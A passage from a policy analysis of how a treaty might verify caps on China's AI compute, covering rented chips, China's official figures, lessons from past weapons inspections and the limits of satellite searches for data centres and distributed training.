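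The delay in sending data between China and the data centres probably doesn't prevent Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large training runs, so it isn't a good reason to discount rented compute. During training, the chips exchange data mostly with each other, and a developer can copy the training data to the site beforehand. ChinaTalk doubts that the chips can be used for such runs because of the delay, but a reader's comment under the article disputes this and suggests that restrictions on exporting Chinese user data are the bigger obstacle.

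A treaty that assigned chips to countries by ownership would have trouble classifying those held by companies like Megaspeed. Renting chips from such a firm has generally been legal under US rules, Grunewald explains, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. But Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office found two employees. The chips were Singaporean on paper, but a Chinese customer used them and might have been able to seize the business that held them.

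Assigning chips by location avoids that argument, but the agreement would still need a separate rule for renting. The rule would have to identify customers by their ultimate parent, or a Chinese firm could avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Dubai. It would also have to specify whether the limit applies to the largest number of chips rented at once or to the yearly average. A company that rents 12,000 chips for one month averages 1,000 over the year, but it could complete a large training run in that month. The countries that host the data centres, even those that had not signed the agreement, would have to require cloud companies to report their customers, including any who resell access.

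### China's official figure

The Chinese government publishes its own national total. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's figure for the end of March. An exaflop (EFLOPS) is a billion billion operations per second.

The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares this with China's machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Much of the apparent gap arises because the Top500 uses a more demanding type of arithmetic and lists only individual machines that their owners choose to enter, and China has stopped entering its best ones. Measured with the Top500's arithmetic, the Chinese total would fall to between 120 and 230 exaflops.

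Converting the official figure to H100e requires several guesses. Counted as 16-bit operations, 1,882 exaflops would equal 1.9 million H100e. The answer would be half that if the ministry had counted 8-bit operations, or if it had added up the speeds in Nvidia's brochures, which assume that a chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. The March announcement doesn't specify the number of bits, though Xinhua (2026) labels the ministry's June figure, 2,185 exaflops, as 16-bit. The March announcement also doesn't break the total down by chip, owner or site, so an outsider can't tell whether the total includes smuggled Nvidia chips, military computers or machines that nobody has switched on.

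The director of China's National Institute of Data Development, another official body, put the country's total at 2,400 exaflops at the end of June, 10 per cent more than the ministry reported for the same date (quoted in Internet Info Agency, 2026). At 16 bits, the difference is about 217,000 H100e, roughly the compute of all the H20s that Nvidia legally sold to China.

The ministry's figures have also risen very fast. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives 788 exaflops for June 2025 and a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1,037 for the end of that year. By March 2026 the total had risen by 1,094 exaflops, or about 1.1 million H100e at 16 bits. This nine-month increase is as much as outside analysts attribute to Huawei and smugglers together for all of 2025. The ministry may have started counting more kinds of facility, companies may have switched on chips they already had,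 or outsiders may have missed a lot of hardware, but the published totals don't show which.

If the 16-bit conversion is right, China's own figure is reasonably close to outside estimates of the chips inside the country, which makes both slightly more credible. A verifier still couldn't treat China's figure as a bound. Officials now have reason to include everything they can because they are advertising an industrial success, but under a cap they would have reason to leave things out.

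### Testing a cap against the estimate

A 90 per cent interval leaves a 5 per cent chance on each side, so its top is an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence. On ChinaTalk's figures, a verifier could therefore certify compliance with a cap only if the cap were about 4.8 million H100e or more, which is 70 per cent above the best estimate. The verifier could prove a violation with the same confidence only if the cap were below 1.8 million.

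The chance that a given cap has already been exceeded depends on the shape of the distribution. A lognormal curve is a natural choice, because it can't fall below zero and has a long upper tail. For a best estimate of 2.8 million, the formula is:

**chance that the stock exceeds the cap = 1 − Φ(ln(cap ÷ 2.8 million) ÷ σ)**

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ, the spread, is ln(4.8 ÷ 1.8) ÷ 3.29, or about 0.30. The table also shows the method's results for ChinaTalk's figures without rented compute, which give a best estimate of 1.8 million and an interval of about 1.15 to 3.0 million.

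| Cap (H100e) | Chance of excess, including rented compute | Chance of excess, chips inside China only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 87% | 37% |
| 3 million | 41% | 4% |
| 4 million | 12% | Under 1% |
| 5 million | 3% | Under 1% |

If rented chips count, China is therefore about as likely to be over a cap of 3 million H100e as under it, but if they don't, a verifier could just about certify compliance. Whether to count rented chips matters more here than any plausible improvement in the smuggling estimate. In both cases the upper bound is about 1.7 times the best estimate. An honest state would have to keep its estimated stock below roughly 60 per cent of its allowance for the other side to be confident that it was complying, and few governments would accept a limit on those terms.

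Errors that several sources share raise the upper bound. If the errors in ChinaTalk's four terms were independent, the upper bound would be only about 4.1 million. The published range already allows for all four terms erring in the same direction, because it runs from the sum of their low ends to the sum of their high ends.

That range, from 1.8 to 4.8 million, assumes that the individual intervals are wide enough. The top of ChinaTalk's range for rented compute is 1.8 million, and replacing it with King's ceiling of 9 million would raise the upper bound on the total to 12 million. Widely used datasets can also contain large errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100e. The error did not affect the figures for China, but it was almost as large as China's entire recorded holdings. ChinaTalk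 is confident only that its total is right "within an order of magnitude", so negotiators who used 4.8 million as a true 95 per cent bound would be trusting the number more than ChinaTalk does.

### What arrived in 2026

Forecasts offer a rare chance to check this kind of analysis against later events. Early in 2026, Grunewald forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips that year, with a 90 per cent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. At roughly 2.5 H100e each, that is 800,000 H100e, with an interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million. Grunewald expected legal H200s to supply about 60 per cent of the total, or 480,000 chips, and Huawei about 25 per cent, with the rest coming from smuggled chips and chips made abroad through front companies.

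By Grunewald's own estimate, only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, a twelfth of the 480,000 forecast. The shortfall arose because Chinese companies ordered very few chips, not because of American limits. Licences reportedly allowed each customer up to 75,000 chips, according to King, so seven customers could have bought the full 480,000. TrendForce had also expected more imports, predicting that Chinese suppliers would win only about half of the country's high-end market in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reports.

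By contrast, the forecast for Huawei now looks too low. It implied about 200,000 H100e of Ascends, partly because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit production. Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026, much of it in chips designed to avoid that shortage.

The forecast for the total may still be right. Huawei's expected output and the H200s add up to 920,000 H100e, and smuggling at the 2025 pace would raise this to 1.4 million, which is also inside the interval. The errors offset each other partly because the sources are substitutes. A company that can't or won't buy an H200 looks for an Ascend, a smuggled chip or a data centre in Malaysia. A shortfall in one source therefore tends to increase another, which makes the total easier to predict than its parts as long as buyers are only trying to meet their own demand. This would not hold for a government set on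 exceeding a cap.

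## How earlier estimates of rival weapons programmes compared with the truth

Nobody has yet been able to check an estimate of a country's AI compute against a full inventory. Analysts of weapons programmes have sometimes been able to check their estimates, after a war, a defection or a change of government opened the files. Those estimates were based on evidence much like that available on chips, including suppliers' records, intercepted shipments and guesses about what factories could make.

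### Iraq's growth medium

The clearest success of procurement data was in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and a UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) went in to check. For four years, Iraq maintained that its biological work had been a defensive research project with ten staff.

UNSCOM tested that story against Iraq's purchases of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), UNSCOM tried in autumn 1994 to draw up a material balance with help from foreign governments. A material balance compares what a state acquired with what it used up and what it still holds, the same kind of calculation as the accounting identity for chips.

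The United Nations (1995) reported in April that an Iraqi state purchasing agency had imported about 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium in 1988 alone. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but by Iraq's own figures they used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the medium would have lasted almost two centuries, and the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. Hospitals also buy medium in packs of a kilogram or less, because it spoils soon after opening, but this had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

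Inspectors found 22 tonnes of the growth medium still in storage. Iraq claimed that it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it and the paperwork. Iraq produced some delivery documents but later admitted that it had "recreated" them. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had very probably bought the medium to make weapons.

The earlier judgement that Iraq had an offensive biological weapons programme was correct. In July 1995 Iraq admitted to the programme but denied having put any of the agents into weapons. In August General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) lists the output Iraq now declared, including at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax. Documents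 that inspectors obtained after the defection also revealed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases for Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment, so four years of inspections had not produced a complete list of imports.

The missing growth medium proved that Iraq was lying, but it did not reliably show how much Iraq had made. In March 2003 UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM, reviewed the figures for the bacterium that causes gas gangrene. Iraq had declared 340 litres, but UNSCOM had calculated from the missing medium that the true amount could be 15 times as large. An internal Iraqi report that inspectors found on a farm also gives 340 litres for 1990, though UNMOVIC suspected that Iraq had made more in other years. In its final accounting, the United Nations (1999) presented no material balance for biological weapons because neither side of the balance had a firm basis.

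Iraq also adjusted its declarations to fit what the inspectors already knew. UNSCOM strongly suspected that a draft declaration from July 1995 contained production figures invented to account for the missing growth medium. Iraq had also declared that it destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, when it had destroyed 83, to hide that it was building its own engines. A government under a compute cap could do the same. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI publish their estimates, so Beijing already knows roughly what total outsiders would find believable. A verifier should probably keep some of its figures secret until the other side has made its declaration.

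### From missing material to imaginary weapons

By 1999 the inspectors could account for all but about 2,160 kilograms, or 5 per cent, of the 42 tonnes of growth medium that Iraq had imported before 1991, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. The Project on Defense Alternatives also lists about 1.6 tonnes of the nerve agent VX and 650 filled munitions whose fate nobody had verified.

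In early 2003 the White House cited gaps in Iraq's accounting as evidence that the country was hiding weapons. It calculated that 2,160 kilograms of unaccounted-for growth medium was enough to produce 26,000 litres of anthrax, three times what Iraq had declared, as well as 1,200 litres of botulinum toxin and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin.

The Iraq Survey Group, a team of American and allied investigators, searched Iraq after the invasion. Its *Bulk BW Agents* concludes that Iraq had probably made thousands of litres of anthrax that it never declared. One former member of the programme told the group that about 550 kilograms of the "lost" growth medium had gone into it. But the group thought it very unlikely that Iraq had kept any of this anthrax until 2003. Iraq appears to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's summary of the group's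 findings. Staff had dumped some of the agent within sight of one of Saddam Hussein's palaces, and said they kept quiet mainly because they were afraid to tell the regime.

The inspectors' suspicions about past production were therefore largely right, but the conclusion about current stocks was wrong. In the accounting identity for chips, the equivalent error would be in the last term, the chips a state no longer has. Setting that term to zero gives a valid upper bound, but officials can go wrong, as they did over Iraq, by treating such a bound as evidence of a stockpile. A state that had discarded old accelerators without keeping records could not prove it.

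A 5 per cent gap would also matter for chips. ChinaTalk estimates that roughly 1.8 million H100 equivalents are inside China. Five per cent of that is 90,000, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month at 40 per cent of peak speed.

### The aluminium tubes

American agencies made a different kind of mistake about Iraq's nuclear programme. In 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for rockets. The *Key Judgments* of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment, reported that most specialists favoured the centrifuge explanation. It added that a few tens of thousands of centrifuges of that size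 could enrich enough uranium for a couple of weapons a year.

Iraq no longer had a centrifuge programme. It had built four centrifuges by 1990 but stopped work on them in 1991, according to the *Case Study* on Iraq by the WMD Commission, a panel that President George W. Bush appointed in 2004. The tubes it sought were for 81-millimetre rockets, and matched the dimensions and material of tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. CIA analysts had argued that Iraq's specifications were far too strict for rockets. After the war, investigators heard that engineers had tightened the specifications in the hope of making the rockets more accurate, and partly to look effective to a demanding superior.

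Every agency agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and most analysts treated this as evidence that they would be. They dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story. The commission points out that almost nothing could have disproved their theory, because they counted both confirming and contrary facts in its favour. The agencies also thought Iraq might have up to 500 tonnes of chemical agent. The Iraq Survey Group found only a small number of old munitions and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991.

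The same agencies had made the opposite error before the Gulf War. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. Inspectors later found one that was much larger and closer to success than the agencies had thought. The commission believes this embarrassment strongly influenced later assessments, and in 2002 analysts worried about being surprised again. Estimates of Chinese compute could likewise go from too low to too high. Analysts who missed Huawei's stock of TSMC dies have good reason to allow for other hidden stocks, but missing one isn't evidence that another exists.

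Political pressure may also have played a part, though investigators disagree. The commission found no evidence that it had changed any analyst's judgment. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, considers the earlier assessments of the nuclear programme generally accurate, and argues that the abrupt shift in the October 2002 assessment suggests policymakers' views had begun to have undue influence. It is similarly unclear whether political pressure affected Washington's estimates of Huawei's output, which also rose sharply within months as policy changed.

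### Libya and the Khan network

Libya is a better test of procurement intelligence because it voluntarily gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003 and let inspectors in. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Libya could therefore compare earlier American assessments with what the inspectors found.

Most of Libya's centrifuge technology came from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. By 2000 American intelligence had discovered that the network was shipping it to Libya, and it later learned that Khan had supplied a weapon design as well. Inspections confirmed that analysts had a fairly accurate picture of the nuclear equipment and material Libya had bought. The commission counts this as a success, and it is probably the best result procurement intelligence achieved in any of these cases. That result depended on penetrating Khan's network, while technical collection,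 such as satellite images, contributed much less.

Analysts were less successful at judging what Libya could do with its purchases. In 1999 they estimated that it could have a nuclear weapon in 2015 at the earliest. In 2001, after learning of the new purchases, they changed that date to 2007. The inspections showed that this was unrealistic, because Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges from the network but had assembled only small test groups. The commission blames analysts' habit of equating procurement with capability. Collectors had gathered far more information about purchases than about Libya's engineers and industry, so analysts gave the purchases too much weight.

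Estimates of Libya's chemical weapons were wrong in both directions. Analysts had inferred the stock from Libya's production capacity and access to ingredients, much as outsiders now estimate Huawei's output from SMIC's wafers. They estimated that Libya had up to 100 tonnes of mustard agent, but it declared about 24. They also estimated that it had made about 1,000 aerial bombs of one type, but it declared more than 3,500 unfilled aerial munitions. The second comparison isn't exact, because the declared total may include other types.

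### What visitors saw at Yongbyon

North Korea was another of Khan's customers. Pakistan's president at the time, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that Khan had supplied the country with nearly two dozen centrifuges. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had started seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials and was building an enrichment plant. By 2007 American officials were saying publicly that they were less certain the programme was still going.

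In November 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall of modern centrifuges at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. Officials said that the hall held 2,000 centrifuges and that they were already enriching uranium, but Hecker could not check this. Analysts had correctly inferred from North Korea's purchases that it had an enrichment programme, but they could not tell that Yongbyon, a site they already knew about, contained a centrifuge plant, whether it was operating or how many machines it had.

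Even the visit provided only a lower bound. North Korea said it had started building the plant in April 2009, and outside experts doubted that anyone could finish one so quickly without having practised somewhere else. A country that has imported two dozen sample machines and a large amount of metal can make its own centrifuges, and the suppliers' records are then of little use for estimating how many it has. As China's chip industry replaces foreign memory and tools with domestic ones, foreign suppliers' records are likewise becoming less useful for estimating how many chips it makes.

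### The Soviet stockpile

The Soviet Union, a large rival that made almost everything itself, is the closest precedent for China. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, the head of Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, said that the Soviet arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*, that was 12,000 more than generally believed, so the accepted figure of about 33,000 was 27 per cent below his.

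The error for uranium was larger. Russia's stock of highly enriched uranium turned out to be more than 1,200 tonnes, over twice the common estimate. A year earlier, the United States had announced a deal to buy 500 tonnes, apparently believing this was most of the stock. An error of 600 tonnes is equivalent to 24,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each, the significant quantity used in nuclear safeguards.

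The later figures are also uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) puts the 1986 peak at just over 40,700 warheads, about 4,300 below Mikhailov's number. No foreign inspectors ever counted the warheads. Bukharin, a Princeton researcher, found that public data allowed only rough estimates of Russia's uranium.

The two governments still agreed on limits, because they chose ones they could check. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that under some treaties each side tracked the other's ready-to-use weapons with satellites and, presumably, spies. Later treaties added declarations and inspections. None of these treaties capped the total stock of warheads or uranium, where an error of a quarter or a half would have made compliance impossible to judge. Negotiators following this precedent would limit large clusters rather than a country's total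 number of chips.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa is the main case in which outsiders checked whether a country had declared everything it had made. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and in 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to work out whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever produced.

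IAEA inspectors used the operating records of South Africa's enrichment plant to reconstruct its output. The calculation can be checked physically, because uranium that enters a plant must leave it as product or waste. The first comparison with the amount South Africa had declared showed apparent discrepancies, and the country gave the inspectors further records and access to staff and sites. The IAEA eventually concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made.

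Such a result depends heavily on the government's attitude. South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe it. Iraq had also destroyed its weapons, but secretly, and it had lied about how many it had made. Inspectors could not settle the matter before they left in 1998 or after they returned in late 2002. A country joining a compute cap would have to decide years in advance to keep records like South Africa's.

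### How far the record applies to chips

Five of the estimates can be compared with a later figure:

| | Estimate | Later figure | Later figure ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet warheads, 1986 | 33,000 | 40,700–45,000 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Soviet highly enriched uranium | About 600 tonnes or less | Over 1,200 tonnes | Over 2 |
| Libyan chemical bombs | 1,000 | Over 3,500 | Over 3.5 |
| Libyan mustard agent | Up to 100 tonnes | 24 tonnes | About 0.24 |
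| Iraqi chemical agent, 2002 | Up to 500 tonnes | No substantial stock | Close to 0 |

In ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute, the upper bound is about 1.7 times the best estimate. That margin would have covered the error in estimates of Soviet warheads, but not the errors in estimates of Soviet uranium or Libyan bombs. These cases can't provide an error rate, because people remember the estimates that were badly wrong, but they do suggest that 1.7 is not an especially cautious margin. If outsiders have underestimated China's compute by a factor of two, as they did with Soviet uranium, the total is 5.6 million H100e, well above the 4.8 million at the top of ChinaTalk's range.

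Two of the historical errors are less likely with chips. Analysts misjudged the aluminium tubes because they had to guess the buyer's purpose, but an H100 counts towards a cap on total stock whatever its owner does with it. Libya could not turn its centrifuge parts into a working plant, whereas a smuggled server usually works once plugged in. Both errors become more likely again when a verifier estimates domestic production from purchases of chipmaking tools.

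The commercial market makes chips harder to count than any of these weapons. Iraq's growth medium attracted attention because the country had so little legitimate use for it, and one import could expose the programme. Chinese companies, by contrast, openly use hundreds of thousands of AI accelerators, and a secret purchase of 50,000 would add less than 3 per cent to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside the country. A verifier of a compute cap mainly needs to know the size of a programme, but for Iraq's biological weapons and the Libyan and North Korean centrifuges, purchases were better evidence that a programme existed than of its size. The aluminium tubes were misleading even about whether a programme existed.

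Chips also leave less physical evidence than uranium enrichment does. Enrichment releases tiny uranium particles that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces long after the machines have gone, but accelerators leave no such trace. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers covert AI research harder to detect than historical weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and the work needs relatively few chips. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, which is a single server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

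On the other hand, each chip is a separate object that can carry its own serial number, unlike a kilogram of uranium. Inspectors of a uranium plant always have some measurement error, even when the operator is honest, but an inspector and an honest chip owner should be able to agree on an exact count.

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those governments managed with nuclear weapons. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, while weaker ones that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret facilities. But Baker's argument depends on inspections and verification mechanisms built into the chips, so it gives little reason to think that outsiders could do as well with estimates alone. The strongest systems for checking weapons and nuclear material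 combined intelligence with on-site inspections. The network that monitors nuclear test bans has a good record without inspections, but its sensors detect explosions and can't measure stockpiles.

Errors in the starting inventory may also lose importance faster for chips than for uranium, which remains usable in weapons indefinitely. Chips fail, and newer models make them uneconomic. If a state hides 200,000 H100e while declaring 2 million, and its declared stock then doubles every year, the hidden chips fall from 10 per cent of the declared stock to just over 1 per cent in three years. But a cap on total stock would prevent that growth, and the old chips would stay valuable because fewer new ones would replace them. If algorithms also kept improving at the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the same 200,000 chips could do as much work after three years as 5.4 million could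 today.

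## Searching for large clusters instead of counting chips

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would be less than 4 per cent of ChinaTalk's best estimate of the compute China can use. The range of that estimate, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, is far too wide for a chip count to show whether the cluster exists. But if all the chips were in one place, they would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). An analyst with satellite images might find the building without knowing how many chips the country owns.

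Counting has the advantage over searching when the chips are scattered. If the same 100,000 H100e were spread across a thousand rooms, counting them from sales records would be no harder than before, but a search for buildings would be almost hopeless. A search therefore suits a cap on cluster size but not one on total stock, and it can enforce a limit on training runs only if a violator has to put its chips in one place.

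### Reading a building from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that a building of similar size surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. Analysts can recognise these features in images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less, which several companies sell.

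Cooling equipment is the most useful of the three because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate the power of the computers inside. At one Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Product specifications suggest that the method could be wrong by a factor of two. Its results have been between 77 and 118 per cent of known values, but Epoch AI had partly tuned the model to those values. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. The first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

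Estimating a site's chips from its power adds another error. A recent version of Epoch AI's catalogue lists the Colossus 2 site in Memphis at 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100e, and an Amazon site in Indiana at 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 has about 50 per cent more compute per megawatt because its chips are different. Epoch AI usually infers the chip model from what the owner has bought, so even a search for buildings relies on sales records. If analysts assumed that a Chinese site held legal H20s when it actually held smuggled B200s, their estimate could be several times too low.

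Images are more useful for checking what a builder has announced. The Emirati company Khazna began building a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman in October 2024. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. FAS found that the steel was only nearing completion in August, though it acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Companies have reason to exaggerate their progress, and a government breaking a cap would want to understate it. An analyst who knew where to look could use images to detect either.

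A dispute over xAI's first Colossus site, also in Memphis, came closer to treaty verification, because outsiders counted objects, compared the count with a legal limit and found a violation. Local permits allowed 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. However, chips can't be counted this way because, unlike turbines, they are kept indoors. Epoch AI's estimates of the site's power, based on its cooling equipment, ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. A rival state could also keep such aircraft out of its airspace.

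Ordinary images show little change once a building is finished, but thermal images can help show whether it is running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises satellite images with 3.5-metre pixels that reveal when a data centre's cooling systems start up, though the company is selling the service. Teague and colleagues concluded that thermal sensors would probably miss a data centre on the seabed unless the water was shallow and calm. They still consider such sites an unlikely way to cheat, and expect observers to have the best chance of detecting them during construction and maintenance.

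Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to FAS, so a verifier has many chances to photograph the cleared land, foundations and equipment by satellite. Archived images should also help with buildings that already exist when an agreement takes effect, because a state that joins in 2028 can't change what satellites photographed in 2026.

### How much compute outsiders have located

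Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres began with 13 large American sites (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). In November 2025 it covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute (404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). By September 2026 it covered 44 per cent across 86 sites (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). On 3 December the estimated share was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

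Koopmanschap and Barten use the 15 per cent figure and rightly treat it as the result of a project that looked only for large sites. The threefold increase in a year confirms that the early figure mostly reflected how much work the researchers had done. But the new figure isn't a detection rate for hidden data centres, because most owners weren't hiding theirs. Epoch AI learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then uses images to confirm them. For example, the *New York Times* alerted it to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. The researchers found cleared land in the right county and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found unknown sites while examining known ones, but only where they already had a reason to look.

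Searching a whole country is a much larger task. FAS reports that commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost about $144 million. Governments have their own satellites, so cost is less of an obstacle for them, but people or software still have to examine the images. FAS concludes that satellite images work well for following construction but poorly for finding unknown data centres.

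The catalogue is also weakest where a cheat would be most likely to operate. Its 96 sites have an average capacity of 157 megawatts, and most are in the United States, where permits are often public. Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts are missing and could together hold a lot of compute. Some large buildings are also hard to assess, such as Amazon's standard data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in less space.

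### The size at which detection fails

The best public test of an automated search used a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Those four used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, and one was a small university cluster.

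Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails. Even if the program could find half of all small sites, it would miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The perfect score on larger sites also doesn't account for false alarms, which matter just as much in a national search. If a country had 500,000 buildings of about the right size and the program wrongly flagged one in a hundred, analysts would have to rule out 5,000 buildings.

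Cooling needs give a physical reason to expect a limit near 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with roughly 10,000 H100e. They compare the cooling equipment that data centres of different sizes need with the equipment on ordinary buildings.

| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mainly on much larger buildings |
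| 1,000 H100e | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 H100e | 100 kilowatts | Packaged air-conditioning units | On 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. At 1,000 H100e the equipment is unremarkable, and at 100 the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records, where a utility will share them, also become less distinctive as sites get smaller. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they photograph the same exteriors.

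From this, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody tries to hide them. They can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if someone does, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They warn that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, which shows that detection is possible at that size, but intelligence agencies or a more determined search might find smaller sites. The effect of concealment is even less certain, because there is hardly any public research on it.

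These limits match some proposed caps much better than others. Aguirre's ban on clusters above 100,000 H100e applies to sites that would be hard to hide. Miotti and colleagues set theirs at 10,000, where a search would catch a careless violator but perhaps not a careful one. Satellites cannot check the same proposals' licensing thresholds of 1,000 and 100 H100e, or the 16 H100e threshold in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. A site too small to be noticed can also break a limit on training.

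A limit in megawatts will also allow more compute each year as chips become more efficient. At the power levels Epoch AI uses, 10 megawatts can run about 6,700 H100s, or enough newer B200s to provide 12,000 H100e. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 a year. After three more years at that rate, a 10-megawatt site could provide almost 50,000 H100e.

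### Should a verifier track chips or data centres?

Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier should mainly track chips. Their main reason is that a violator could distribute training, for example by splitting 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is below the range where Clymer's program succeeded. A verifier could also confuse these sites with many ordinary data centres. Scher and Thiergart put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at about 500 worldwide, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

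Distributed training used to be impractical because the chips in a conventional run exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine what they have learned. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet combined their results only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). A more recent method, from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also tolerates failures at individual sites. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises an experiment that used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over ordinary internet links. The method needed 236 times less bandwidth than conventional distributed training, and the model did as well on standard language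 benchmarks as one trained in a single data centre.

These models are still small. A version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as they do. Google has trained much larger models, including Gemini Ultra, across several data centres, but over its own fast network. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that internet training is growing about twentyfold a year and is technically feasible at the frontier, but that the developers who rely on it are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. A government that already had the chips wouldn't face that obstacle. Its training would be less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart argue that even a 30 per cent higher cost would be acceptable to a state determined to cheat. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also finds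 that splitting a run among small sites is feasible but takes more hardware in total, which makes chip registries one of the best countermeasures.

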